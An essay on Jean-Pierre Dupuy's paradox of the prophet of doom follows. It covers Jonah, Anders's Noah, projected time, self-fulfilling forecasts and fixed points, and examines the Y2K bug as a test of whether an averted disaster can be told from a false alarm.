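# The prophet of doom paradox: Jean-Pierre Dupuy on warnings that defeat themselves

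## What is the paradox of the prophet of doom?

The paradox of the prophet of doom, or Jonah's paradox, is that a warning that prevents a catastrophe seems afterwards to have been false. People believe the warning and act on it, so the catastrophe it foretold never comes. If they had ignored it, the catastrophe would have struck and the prophet would have been right. It seems, then, that a prophet of doom can hardly be both useful and correct.

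The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has built much of his later work on this problem. On his Stanford University page, he writes that he has a background in mathematics and logic, is based at the École Polytechnique in Paris, and turned to the subject of catastrophe in 2001. In March of that year, he presented a first version of *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* to a seminar on risk at the French state planning commission. The book was published in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, and appeared in English in 2022 as *How to Think About Catastrophe*. In it, Dupuy proposes "enlightened doomsaying", which means treating a future catastrophe as real and fated so that people believe in it enough to prevent it.

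### Jonah, Noah and Hans Jonas

In the Bible, God orders Jonah to proclaim judgment on the city of Nineveh, but Jonah sets off for Tarshish instead. After a storm and three days inside a great fish, he goes to Nineveh and announces that the city will fall in forty days. The Ninevites fast and repent. As Sefaria's *Jonah* translates it, God then "renounced the punishment that had been planned for them", and the city does not fall.

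Jonah is furious. One old explanation, which Dupuy adopts, is that he feared for his standing as a prophet. Deuteronomy's test of a true prophet is that his prophecies come true, and Reform (2021), a British church magazine, suggests Jonah was afraid that God would forgive the Ninevites and leave him to face them as a false prophet in a foreign city. In the biblical text, however, Jonah complains only that he knew God to be merciful. The Posen Library, an anthology of Jewish writing, finds in the book the lesson that a prophet's role is to bring about repentance, not to predict the future. By that standard, Jonah succeeded. His prophecy can also be read as fulfilled, since Nineveh did turn itself around and, as Reform points out, the Hebrew verb translated as "overthrown" can also mean that.

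*J.L. Austin and the Book of Jonah* (1988), an essay published fourteen years before Dupuy's book, already states the general moral in the line "All good prophets are false prophets".

His second story comes from Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German Jewish philosopher who retold the tale of the flood more than once. Dupuy quotes one version at length in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. In it, Noah is tired of announcing a catastrophe that never comes and that no one takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which custom allows only when a man is mourning a child or a wife, and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He replies that many have, and that the dead are the people in the crowd. When they ask when this happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." He explains that he is mourning tomorrow's dead today because no one will be left to mourn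 them the day after tomorrow. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks at the door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false." A roofer comes next and tells him it is raining over the mountains.

The carpenter believes Noah and sets out to prove him wrong, and sees no conflict between the two. An ark cannot stop the flood, but it can falsify the part of the prophecy that says nobody will survive to mourn.

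Hans Jonas, a fellow student of Anders at Marburg, treated the matter as a question of fairness. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, his book on ethics for a technological age, he wrote that people make prophecies of doom to avert the doom, and that it would be the height of injustice to deride the alarmists later because things turned out less badly. He added, "To have been wrong may have been their merit." The "may" is necessary, since some alarmists are wrong because people listened to them, and others because the danger would not have struck even if everyone had ignored them. Jonas offers no way to tell these cases apart.

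In his 2020 article *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy reads much more into the remark. He takes Jonas to mean that an effective prophet of doom has to be a false one, who publicly announces a future while knowing that the announcement will prevent it. That does not follow, since an alarmist can be unsure whether anyone will listen, and most presumably are.

In French, the prophet Jonah has the same name as the philosopher Jonas. Dupuy uses this in a chapter title, "Predicting the Future in Order to Change It (Jonah vs. Jonas)", which Matthew Childs lists in *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of the translation. In a later text, *Penser les événements extrêmes*, Dupuy (2010) names a whole family of paradoxes after both men, because both faced the dilemma of having to announce a catastrophe as part of an inescapable future in order to prevent it. The passage also appears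 in his book *The Mark of the Sacred*, and Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* (2015) quotes the English version, in which Dupuy speaks of "the fine name of Jonah". He reaches the paradox through nuclear deterrence, where he finds the same structure. If a threat deterred perfectly, no one would ever carry it out, so the enemy would never have proof that anyone meant it.

### Can a prophecy that prevents its own fulfilment be true?

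These stories raise two problems that are easily confused, though solving one may not solve the other. The logical problem is whether a prophecy can be true if it prevents the event it foretells. The credibility problem is why people disbelieve the prophet beforehand and mock him afterwards.

A prophecy meant to prevent the disaster it predicts cannot be both true and effective. Suppose a prophet announces that the city will fall in forty days. If the announcement leads people to save the city, it was false. If the city falls, the announcement was true but failed in its purpose. Dupuy's favourite illustration is the judge who kills people destined to commit a crime, so that they never commit it. Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report" is a variation on this theme, and in Steven Spielberg's film adaptation one character objects that it isn't the future if you stop it.

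The paradox depends on the prophet saying flatly what will happen. Most people who warn of disasters give a conditional warning instead. They say what will happen if nobody does anything about it, and prevention does not make that statement false. Dupuy gives the example of Bison Futé, the French service that warns motorists about the worst days for traffic. According to Dupuy, it announces what the roads would be like if drivers did not change their departure times or routes. If enough of them leave on Friday instead of Saturday, and Saturday's roads are clear, the forecast was still right.

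In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper he gave at Stanford in 2005, Dupuy explains that announcing a possible disaster to change people's behaviour raises no logical or metaphysical problem. In the ordinary picture of time, the future branches, and prevention means steering away from one of the branches. The averted catastrophe never happens, but it will always be true that it could have happened. The warner was describing that branch, so the future that arrives doesn't have to match the description.

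He is less consistent about how to classify traffic forecasts. In the same Stanford paper he lists the next day's traffic, along with election results and inflation, among the things experts foretell as if they were written in the stars, and he calls such experts the prophets of modern societies. In the 2010 article he describes Bison Futé as announcing what the traffic *will* be, with the obvious but unacknowledged aim of keeping drivers off the road. Perhaps both descriptions fit. A forecaster can state a jam as a plain fact while every listener silently adds "unless enough of us stay at home". If so, whether a warning is conditional depends less on its grammar than on how the speaker and audience understand it.

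A prophet, in Dupuy's sense, rules out that unstated addition, because he claims to announce the only future there will be. The biblical prophet also has great public prestige. His listeners take his word for God's, so his prophecy changes what they do, and he has to allow for that change. Cassandra, the Trojan prophetess, did not have this problem. A god had condemned her never to be heeded, so her prophecies could not defeat themselves.

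Dupuy defends speaking as a prophet in this demanding sense to avert a disaster, even though a conditional warning would avoid the contradiction. In the 2010 article he dismisses the conditional alternative as a supermarket metaphysics, in which possible futures are like options on a shelf. His more serious reason is that people do not believe in a catastrophe they regard as only one option among several.

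### Why people disbelieve the warner

The warner in Dupuy's account fares badly whatever happens. People hear him but carry on as before. If the disaster comes, they show him no gratitude and may even accuse him of causing it. If it does not come, they ridicule him for playing Cassandra, although her prophecies were true. Dupuy complains that no one seems to consider that the disaster may not have happened because people heeded a warning.

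Wording a warning conditionally does not help much, because even if the warning is true, people who notice only that nothing happened can still laugh at it. Drivers presumably forgive Bison Futé when a predicted jam does not appear because jams return every summer and they have sat in some of them. Someone who helps to prevent a disaster that would have happened only once cannot point to earlier ones, which is why people still argue over cases like the Y2K computer problem.

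Dupuy argues that people fail to act before a catastrophe because they cannot believe the worst will happen, even when they have every reason to know that it will. As he puts it, "we do not believe what we know." He directs this argument against the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay measures against grave and irreversible damage, because the rule assumes that uncertainty holds people back. His main example is climate change. Scientists had made the danger public decades earlier. Their forecasts for the end of the century ranged from two to six degrees of warming, but Dupuy attributes half of that range to uncertainty about what people would do to cut emissions. He finds it absurd to suppose that people fail to act because they do not know how they will act.

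Dupuy draws on the French philosopher Henri Bergson's memories of the outbreak of the First World War to describe what it is like to know something without believing it. Before August 1914, war had appeared to Bergson "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". When he learned on 4 August that Germany had declared war on France, he was shocked, but also struck that something so enormous could enter reality "with so little fuss". Bergson held elsewhere that an artist creates the possibility of a work at the same moment as the work itself. Dupuy extends this idea to disasters, arguing that people come to see a catastrophe as possible only once it has occurred, and that soon afterwards it seems part of the normal order of things.

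Dupuy also uses this to explain the mockery. To prevent a catastrophe, people must believe that it is possible before it happens. If they succeed, it never becomes possible, because only its occurrence would have made it so. They continue to think of it as something that could not have happened, and the work of prevention looks wasted. This is hard to reconcile with Dupuy's other statement, that an averted catastrophe forever remains something that could have taken place. The two are compatible only if that statement describes the logic of prevention and the explanation of the mockery describes how people actually look back on it. In that case, the explanation is a psychological claim and needs psychological evidence.

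Dupuy's evidence is thin. Besides Bergson's memory, he cites an English researcher's principle that communities recognise a risk to the extent that they think solutions exist. He also cites Primo Levi, who wanted to understand why many European Jews could not believe in the extermination even as it reached them, and who quoted an old German adage, "Things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist." These cases make it plausible that disbelief can survive good information, but they do not show that it is the chief obstacle. Dupuy himself suggests another obstacle when he describes politicians as unable to see more than a few years ahead or beyond their own borders. Such a government might believe a forecast and still leave the problem to its successors.

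### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling prophecy

If Dupuy is right about disbelief, the warner has to make the catastrophe seem more real than a conditional warning can. Doing so brings back the logical problem and adds a new risk, because people who are certain of disaster may give up.

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that makes itself false by changing what people do, while a self-fulfilling prophecy makes itself true in the same way. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton discussed predictions that defeat themselves, and his 1948 essay made the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" famous. A single prediction can have both effects. Suppose an economist whom everyone trusts announces that a financial bubble will burst in June. Investors sell at once, and the bubble bursts that day. The announcement causes the crash but, as Dupuy observes of such forecasts, makes its own date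 wrong.

Whether a prediction of war or peace comes true also depends on how its audience responds. Dupuy takes from the German philosopher Karl Jaspers the idea that people who are certain war is imminent help to bring it about through their certainty, while people who are certain of peace grow careless and drift into war. Dupuy uses this idea to criticise the French "collapsologists", writers who predict the breakdown of industrial civilisation. One of them, the politician Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that the collapse was certain around 2030, give or take a few years, and that human beings could now alter its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks such statements make the collapse more likely by discouraging the people who might act.

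Whether a prophecy of doom defeats or fulfils itself therefore depends on whether the people who believe it set to work or resign themselves. Noah's warning moves a carpenter to help build the ark, whereas Cochet's, if Dupuy is right, leads to paralysis. Dupuy wants the prophet to speak of the future as fixed, as Cochet does, and still move people to act. He therefore has to use a self-fulfilling prophecy to solve a problem that has the nature of a self-defeating one. He thinks the ordinary picture of time as branching doesn't allow this, so he replaces it with one he calls projected time.

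## How does Dupuy try to solve it, and does his answer work?

Dupuy calls the ordinary picture, in which time branches like a decision tree, "occurring time." In this picture, what people do now causes what happens later, and if they had acted differently, later events would have been different. Philosophers call this second relation counterfactual dependence.

Projected time is a loop in which people's actions produce the future and their expectation of that future shapes their actions. Gillouard (2020) explains in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe* that Dupuy keeps the future's causal dependence on action but drops its counterfactual dependence. People in projected time believe that they are producing the future, but also that it would have been the same if they had acted otherwise. Shores (2022) compares Dupuy with the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze in *Diabolical Diagramming* and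 recalls Dupuy's example of Oedipus, who fulfils the prophecy about him despite his parents' efforts and his own to prevent it.

In projected time there is only one future, so an event that never happens was never possible. Prevention requires a disaster that is possible but does not occur, so Dupuy accepts that prevention is unthinkable in projected time.

Dupuy looks here for help against disasters, odd as that seems, because the forecaster has to announce a future that will still come true after people have heard the forecast and reacted to it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. The prophet finds one by a trick. He claims to read the future in the word of God, but he has worked out how his listeners will respond and chosen a future that their response will bring about. In his 2020 article, Dupuy remarks that the trick works even better if the listeners do not know they are part of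 it.

A community can also knowingly do this to itself. Dupuy's best example is French five-year planning as Pierre Massé conceived it. The economist Roger Guesnerie described its aim as an image of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and credible enough to prompt the actions that would bring it about. Suppose a steelmaker builds a new mill because the plan includes growth in car production, and carmakers expand because the plan includes more steel. Each treats the planned future as fixed, although they all know that it depends on what they do. A utopian plan would fail because people's reactions to it would not bring it about.

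### "Barring an accident"

If the planners replace the desirable future with a catastrophe, the loop no longer closes, because people who believe in the catastrophe act to stop it. Dupuy concedes that the catastrophe therefore cannot be the fixed point, so he adds a proviso. He says the doomsayer should look for an image of the future repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent it, "barring an accident".

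In the 2005 paper, Dupuy gives the accident a very small probability, ε (epsilon), and argues that deterrence works with probability 1-ε because there is a probability ε that it will not work. In occurring time this would be a tautology, since a lock that fails once in a thousand times works the other 999. Dupuy means something stronger, because he holds that the statement is false when ε is zero. If deterrence were perfect, the future would contain no catastrophe. In projected time the catastrophe would then be impossible, so nobody would have a reason to fear it and deterrence would fail. Any ε above zero puts the catastrophe back into the future and restores the fear.

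Dupuy insists that the accident is actual, not another branch, and that it is written into the future "rather like a slip of the pen". He holds that the future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, and he calls this a "superposition", a word he borrows from quantum mechanics.

According to Gillouard, the argument comes from debates on nuclear deterrence, where the strategist Bernard Brodie held that deterrence is so effective because its success is uncertain. Brodie's claim is easy to accept without a loop in time, because leaders who think a war could start by accident are likely to be more careful than those who think it could not.

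Near misses are Dupuy's main illustration of a catastrophe that is both present and absent. He writes that the world came very close to nuclear war dozens of times during the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that deterrence had not worked and that "we lucked out". Dupuy replies that the near misses may have protected people from complacency. The fixed point would then be an apocalypse that almost happened but did not. To convey the feeling, he tells how his daughter flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the same flight disappeared into the sea. He doubts that he would have felt the same fear if she had flown a year before the crash. However, the near misses are weak evidence about deterrence, because a world that had merely been lucky would have the same record. Dupuy himself says that both readings are right.

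His other illustration is the title of "The Minority Report". In Dick's story, three seers foresee crimes, and when one of them disagrees, the dissenting vision accompanies the majority's, like a dissenting opinion in a US Supreme Court judgment. Dupuy wants a prophecy of happiness to include misfortune in the same way, as a watermark. The happiness would "contain" the misfortune in both senses, having it inside and holding it back.

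### Necessary but not certain

Dupuy complains that the collapsologists misread enlightened doomsaying as the advice that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they hold it to be certain. He calls this formula an absurdity and thinks they confuse what is certain with what is necessary. Cochet's certainty about 2030 is the highest degree of confidence, since in the same passage, which Gillouard quotes, he called the collapse possible from 2020 and probable in 2025. In the 2015 book that defined collapsology, Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens wrote that calling the collapse certain opens the possibility of avoiding its catastrophic consequences.

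Dupuy distinguishes necessity from certainty. A coin that has landed under a cup can no longer show its other face, but nobody who hasn't looked is certain which face is up. Dupuy goes further than this example, since he thinks the future is itself partly indeterminate and not merely hidden. On his view the future is necessary, but nobody is entitled to be certain of the catastrophe. This distinction helps explain why, as Declerck and Macraigne report in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, he accuses Servigne and Stevens of closing off the future even though he wants a fixed future himself.

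Dupuy is partly to blame for the misreading. The subtitle of his 2002 book means "When the Impossible Is Certain". Defilippi (2021), in *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, quotes passages from Dupuy's book that recommend acting as if one faced a fate, in order to avert it, and say that the catastrophe must be made inescapable. Defilippi understands the proposal to be that people should think of the catastrophe as certain. His example of this in practice is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. The *Bulletin* set the clock at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, at two minutes in 1953 and at seventeen in 1991. Since the hands can move back, midnight is not a fixed future, and the clock looks more like a conditional warning with a frightening picture attached.

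Dupuy has also changed his mind about ε. In 2005 he treated it as a probability, though one that behaves like those in quantum mechanics. In 2020 he denies that the uncertainty can be a probability at all, because probabilities presuppose alternatives and a necessary future has none. He now gives the catastrophe a "weight", which should be infinitesimal for a nuclear world war. This keeps the loop from turning back into a tree. But people can compare a probability with evidence and use it to decide how much effort a threat deserves, and it is unclear what they should do with a small weight that isn't a probability. It is also unclear what "works with probability 1-ε" can still mean.

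### Forecasts that survive their own announcement

The idea of a fixed point is easier to test with ordinary probabilities. Suppose an agency announces that the risk of some disaster is *p*, and people take more care when *p* is higher, so that the true risk after the announcement is 0.6(1-*p*).

| Announced risk | True risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 37.5% | 37.5% |
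| 90% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% |

The forecast is correct only if *p* = 0.6(1-*p*), so 1.6*p* = 0.6 and *p* = 37.5%. The prophet of doom is in the bottom row, where announcing certain disaster removes the risk. The accurate forecaster leaves people with a 37.5% chance of disaster, and could make them much safer by wrongly announcing 90%. A fixed point makes the forecast agree with the outcome, but the outcome may still be bad.

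Sometimes no fixed point exists. Suppose people ignore any announced risk below 20%, but at 20% or more they take measures that cut the true risk from 60% to 2%. If the agency announces 10%, the risk stays at 60%. If it announces 20% or 60%, the risk falls to 2%. If it then truthfully announces 2%, people relax and the risk returns to 60%, so a 2% forecast can come true only if people are willing to act on a risk that low.

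This is close to what Dupuy needs. He gives the catastrophe a tiny weight in his future and assumes that any weight above zero will keep people vigilant. That assumption is hard to reconcile with his complaint that people fail to act even on catastrophes they know are coming. He could answer that in projected time the accident is real, not just a 2% possibility. But people would then have to respond to the fact that it is real and ignore its tiny weight, and Dupuy offers no evidence that they do.

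Long before Dupuy, economists asked whether a public forecast can be correct if it changes what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) took up the question in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon did so the same year in an article on election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that they used a theorem from topology to show that a correct forecast exists if the quantity stays within bounds and people's response is continuous. For risk, this means that if true risk is plotted against announced risk, an unbroken curve must somewhere cross the line where the two are equal. The 20% threshold breaks the curve, so it can jump over the line. A large population in which everyone has a different threshold would respond almost smoothly, but a single government deciding whether to order an evacuation would not.

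Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would need to know people's whole response to the forecast, including how much they will believe it, and that each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

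Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank runs are his example of tracking, and the steelmaker and the carmakers in the planning example are trackers too. A warning works best on hermits who help when they think the common good is in peril and otherwise leave it to others. Trackers will carry on as before if they expect everyone else to.

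Dupuy has helped develop a game-theoretic version of his idea. In standard theory, each player treats the other players' strategies as fixed and chooses the best reply. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, instead suppose that the players predict one another perfectly, so that all of them know the outcome and the reasoning that leads to it. An outcome is an equilibrium only if it is stable when every player knows it in advance. Dupuy had conjectured in 2000 that such an outcome would always exist, would be unique, and would be one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. According to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), this is correct for games in which players move in turn, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between outcomes. Games with simultaneous moves have at most one such equilibrium, and some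 have none. These results show that reasoning from a foreseen outcome can be consistent. They do not show whether such reasoning would frighten anyone into action, because the players are perfectly rational and already believe what they know.

### Objections and replies

Shores reconstructs Dupuy's most technical answer to the logical problem of how a prophecy can be true if it prevents what it foretells. The doomsayer names a date and says that the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by then. Dupuy lets the truth of such statements depend on when someone makes them, so the prophecy is true when uttered and becomes false if the date arrives without a catastrophe. This may be consistent, but the same reasoning would also make a doomsayer's prophecy true when the danger was imaginary.

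A conditional warning avoids the problem without a new theory of time, but Dupuy objects that people do not believe in a catastrophe that is only one of several possibilities. Gillouard doubts that Dupuy's own version escapes this difficulty. If the catastrophe is inevitable but people can postpone it indefinitely, they will again picture two futures, one in which it strikes and one in which it never does. Dupuy would answer that the two futures are superposed and do not branch, but a listener may not notice the difference. The philosopher and psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel, whom Gillouard also discusses, considers the claim that the catastrophe is both inevitable and avoidable an unconvincing subtlety.

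Another worry is that a fated future discourages people. Dupuy shares it, and on his Stanford University page he presents his view as a third position beyond fatalism and complacency. The catastrophe is meant to deter people, and its absence leaves room for hope. He adds that people still cause the future even if it is fixed. But someone deciding whether to make a sacrifice wants to know whether things would go worse without it, and in projected time they would go the same way. Shores, too, asks how the future can depend on the present causally but not counterfactually.

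But belief in doom does not always paralyse people. Gillouard gives the example of the French philosopher Simone Weil, who predicted in 1934 that modern civilisation would collapse and went on working against oppression until her death. Castel imagines people who are sure that humanity will end within a few centuries, and expects some of them to keep fighting for the good until the end and others to abandon all restraint. One life and a thought experiment do not show how most people would react.

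Gillouard also objects that Dupuy's answer fits nuclear war better than climate change. A nuclear war might begin with a single error that vigilant people can keep putting off, but climate change comes from countless everyday activities, so there is no accident to postpone. This is awkward for Dupuy, whose main example is climate change.

The scheme also requires many people to share one image of the future. Shores doubts that those who profit from fossil fuels would adopt an image that works against their interests, and thinks that expecting them to refuse could discourage everyone else. He cites a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff about five wealthy men who consulted Rushkoff on the future. One was building a bunker, and they spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society collapsed. They seem to have believed in the catastrophe, but they were preparing to survive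 it rather than prevent it. Dupuy can point to French planning as proof that people can coordinate on a common future, but the planners were offering a future that people wanted. Shores prefers a branching picture drawn from Deleuze, in which the future is undecided and weaker groups have to fight for it. He gives no more evidence than Dupuy that his picture would move people to act.

According to Shores, Pelopidas (2008) objects in *From incredulity to action* that Dupuy never translates his ideas into politics, and that people who notice how hard the ideas are to apply may simply hope for good luck. Pelopidas also suspects that people must already have lived through a severe catastrophe to be wary enough of the next. Near misses might supply some of that experience with less harm. Dupuy admits that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action", but he thinks the chief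 obstacle is conceptual and has to be cleared before any political programme can succeed.

The hardest question for Dupuy is whether projected time can persuade anyone who knows why he chose it. He requires a metaphysics to be consistent and, as Shores quotes him, "not true, but useful". He compares this with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that one may choose a non-Euclidean geometry because it is more convenient. But a physicist can calculate in a convenient geometry without believing it is true. The problem Dupuy set out to solve was a lack of belief, and people do not usually come to believe something because they are told it would be useful to believe it.

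Dupuy could appeal to imagination. The 2002 book, as Defilippi quotes it, describes a simulated fear that reveals what people value beyond comparison, and people can be moved by a story they know is invented. But projected time would then be a way of picturing the future vividly, which someone who thinks that time branches could also use. Dupuy could instead treat the fixed future as a convention, like the French plan, which worked although everyone knew it was a plan. But the steelmaker had an ordinary reason to follow the plan, because the mill would be profitable if the carmakers followed it too. The convention gives a doomsayer's listeners no such reason. Once they know that he is speaking of fate in order to move them, they have to rely on the evidence for the danger, which a conditional warning would have given them anyway.

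## How can an averted disaster be told from a false alarm?

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, either their actions prevented it or it was never going to happen. Jonas offered no way to tell these cases apart, but a short calculation shows which evidence would help.

Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, it strikes 90% of the time when people ignore the warning and 10% of the time when they heed it. If it is imaginary, it never strikes. If people heed the warning and nothing happens, the probability that the threat was real falls only slightly, from 50% to (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5), or 47%. If they ignore the warning and nothing happens, it falls to (0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or 9%.

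| Response to the warning | Chance that a real threat does nothing | Probability that the threat was real, once nothing has happened |
|---|---|---|
| People heed it | 90% | 47% |
| People half heed it | 50% | 33% |
| People ignore it | 10% | 9% |

When everyone has taken precautions, a quiet outcome is therefore almost no evidence for either the people who mock the warner or the warner who says the precautions worked. Better evidence comes from places where people ignored the warning, faults that engineers found and repaired, and models of what would have happened without the precautions. The table has a middle row because people who seem to have ignored a warning may still have had some protection, and much of the argument about the Y2K computer problem is about how much they had.

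### The Y2K bug

The Y2K bug, or millennium bug, was a fault in the way computers stored dates. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), traced it to the 1950s and 1960s, when memory was so expensive that programmers recorded years with two digits. They expected the fault to disappear as owners replaced their machines and software. But much of the old code was still running in the 1990s, and a program that stored the year 2000 as "00" could treat it as 1900. A pension system with this fault would calculate the age of someone born in 1935 as minus 35.

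The Australian economist John Quiggin was one of the few public sceptics before 2000. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) describes how people extended a plausible claim about old mainframe programs to personal computers and then to almost anything electronic. A 1998 British parliamentary briefing listed vending machines, safes, lifts and vehicles among the things that might fail. The most frightening forecasts were about chips embedded in equipment, because nobody could repair them without scrapping much of the equipment. Some people expected severe economic damage, and a minority stored food and water. The Senate committee feared that a loss of faith in banks and investments could cause economic turmoil even if few computers failed.

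By late 1999, officials in the English-speaking countries said they had largely fixed the Y2K problem at home but were worried about other countries. In November, Taskforce 2000, a British private-sector body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year.

John Koskinen, who coordinated the American Y2K effort, restated his warning just after January 1, 2000. He said it had been clear to him two years earlier that the world as people knew it would end if nobody did more than they had already done. The warning was conditional, so the quiet January that followed neither refuted nor confirmed it.

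Nobody kept consistent accounts of the cost. The same committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gives the US Commerce Department's estimate of about $100 billion for American government and business together, and the consultancy Gartner's estimate of $150–225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion, and the higher figure came from a *Newsweek* journalist. Some of this money paid for new systems that organisations would have bought a few years later anyway.

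The repairs left little public evidence. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies reported having already had Y2K faults, almost none of which the public had noticed. Quiggin takes this figure from the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired. The faults therefore seem to have been common but usually quick to fix.

Some programmers remember more dangerous cases. In a comment on Quiggin's later essay *Y2K*, one software engineer recalls finding faults that would have affected a company that tested samples for millions of patients in Queensland. The samples were perishable and some of the tests urgent, so a breakdown would also have created a backlog. Another commenter, who found no real problems himself, says a team could check a hundred modules, find nothing, and then find a bug in the next one that might be trivial or far-reaching.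 These are recollections by anonymous people who take some pride in their work, but no official evaluation collected better evidence.

By contrast, the most frightening part of the warning, the failure of embedded chips, already looked like a false alarm before 1 January 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2–3% of the chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

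### What failed in January 2000

The Senate committee compiled a long list of faults, although it could not verify each one or be sure that the date change had caused it. A ground station for American intelligence satellites failed. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. In Russia's far east, 8,900 people lost their heating when a boiler pump stopped. The BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* reports that the bug was blamed for incorrect Down's syndrome test results given to more than 150 pregnant women in Britain. That was a serious harm, but most entries on the committee's list are wrong dates on bills and tickets.

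A few entries come close to a controlled comparison, because they involve people who ignored the warning and then experienced the fault. Some American merchants did not install a free upgrade to their credit card software and charged customers twice. Missing upgrades also caused a small trucking firm in Portland to lose access to its accounts, and air conditioning and lifts to fail in government buildings in Kazakhstan. The fault caused these people inconvenience, as Quiggin would have predicted.

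Fixing the Y2K bug also caused problems. New Y2K-compliant software filled the government pages of Milwaukee's telephone directory with errors, and Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 department stores, filed for bankruptcy and cited its Y2K costs as one reason.

### Countries and small firms that did little

Quiggin's main evidence is that countries and businesses that did little about the Y2K bug suffered nothing like the predicted disruption. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. The country limited repairs to critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even those repairs were inadequate. Quiggin adds that Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. Many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States were also unprepared.

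This result carries more weight because both sides had stated their predictions beforehand. Officials believed the laggards were in trouble, so governments planned to withdraw embassy staff. Quiggin had argued in the press in September 1999 that the bug might never cause problems.

The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use diagnostic tools and experience from those that had started early, so they may have repaired far more in the last two months of 1999 than observers realised. Multinational companies fixed their foreign plants and pressed their host countries to prepare. Many organisations turned their computers' clocks back, and others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty overnight. Defenders of the spending also argue that the United States had more computers and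 more complicated connections between them. Koskinen testified that perhaps half of the delegates at the first United Nations meeting on the subject, in December 1998, did not know why they were there. By June 1999, he said, nearly all of the 170 or so countries attending had mounted a serious effort.

There was also some concealment. Thirty-two countries, including Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had reported many. *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, in Deseret News, reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that people abroad had been embarrassed and kept quiet. Problems in Italy included a court computer in Bari that erased the court's records for 1999. But small failures, such as a company's wrong invoice, are much easier to hide than large ones, such as a national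 blackout.

Quiggin finds it absurd to explain Italy's calm by a shortage of computers, because on the standard account the countries with the oldest machines and programs should have suffered most. The experts had said that someone had to check every device individually, so he also doubts that laggards could have relied on other people's work. He asks why, if they could, Australia didn't do the same.

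His doubt seems only half right. When a supplier repairs a widely sold program, the repair reaches every customer, including Italian ones, but it doesn't help an Italian ministry that wrote its own program. Suppliers' repairs could therefore explain much of the lack of trouble among small firms, which mostly buy their software, but less of it among large organisations. His question about Australia is harder to answer, because somebody had to make the first repairs but not every rich country had to be among the first.

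A more basic difficulty is that the laggards show only what happens to people who do nothing while others make repairs, not what would have happened if nobody had made any. Quiggin recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing things only after they break, for all but critical systems that must run without interruption. The President's Council came close to agreeing about small firms when it explained that they had probably fixed their faults too quickly to report them. But fixing on failure requires available engineers and suppliers with a working upgrade, and both might have been scarce if every large organisation had broken down in the same week.

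Quiggin answers this too, arguing that the failures should have come gradually, because accounting programs process past and future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner expected 35% of the failures to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse. But many organisations had already done much of their repair work by then, so they had heeded the warning before the calm of 1999. The argument counts against spending more from mid-1999 onwards, and it is little help in judging the money already spent.

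On this evidence, the fault was real and widespread, and without repairs to hospital, payment and benefit systems, January 2000 would have brought many more failures, some of them serious. The evidence does not support the forecasts of general collapse. Organisations probably also wasted a good deal of money on things like checking microwave ovens, which Quiggin remembers from his time on the board of a government agency. How much they wasted is unknown. Australia's programme cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official report on it was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, mainly because of what experts had told it in 1998 and early 1999. That advice may justify the decision, but it does not show how much of the money was well spent. The Canberra Times article *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports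 that advocates of the work have treated the lack of disruption as evidence that it paid off, which is the mistake in the first row of the table.

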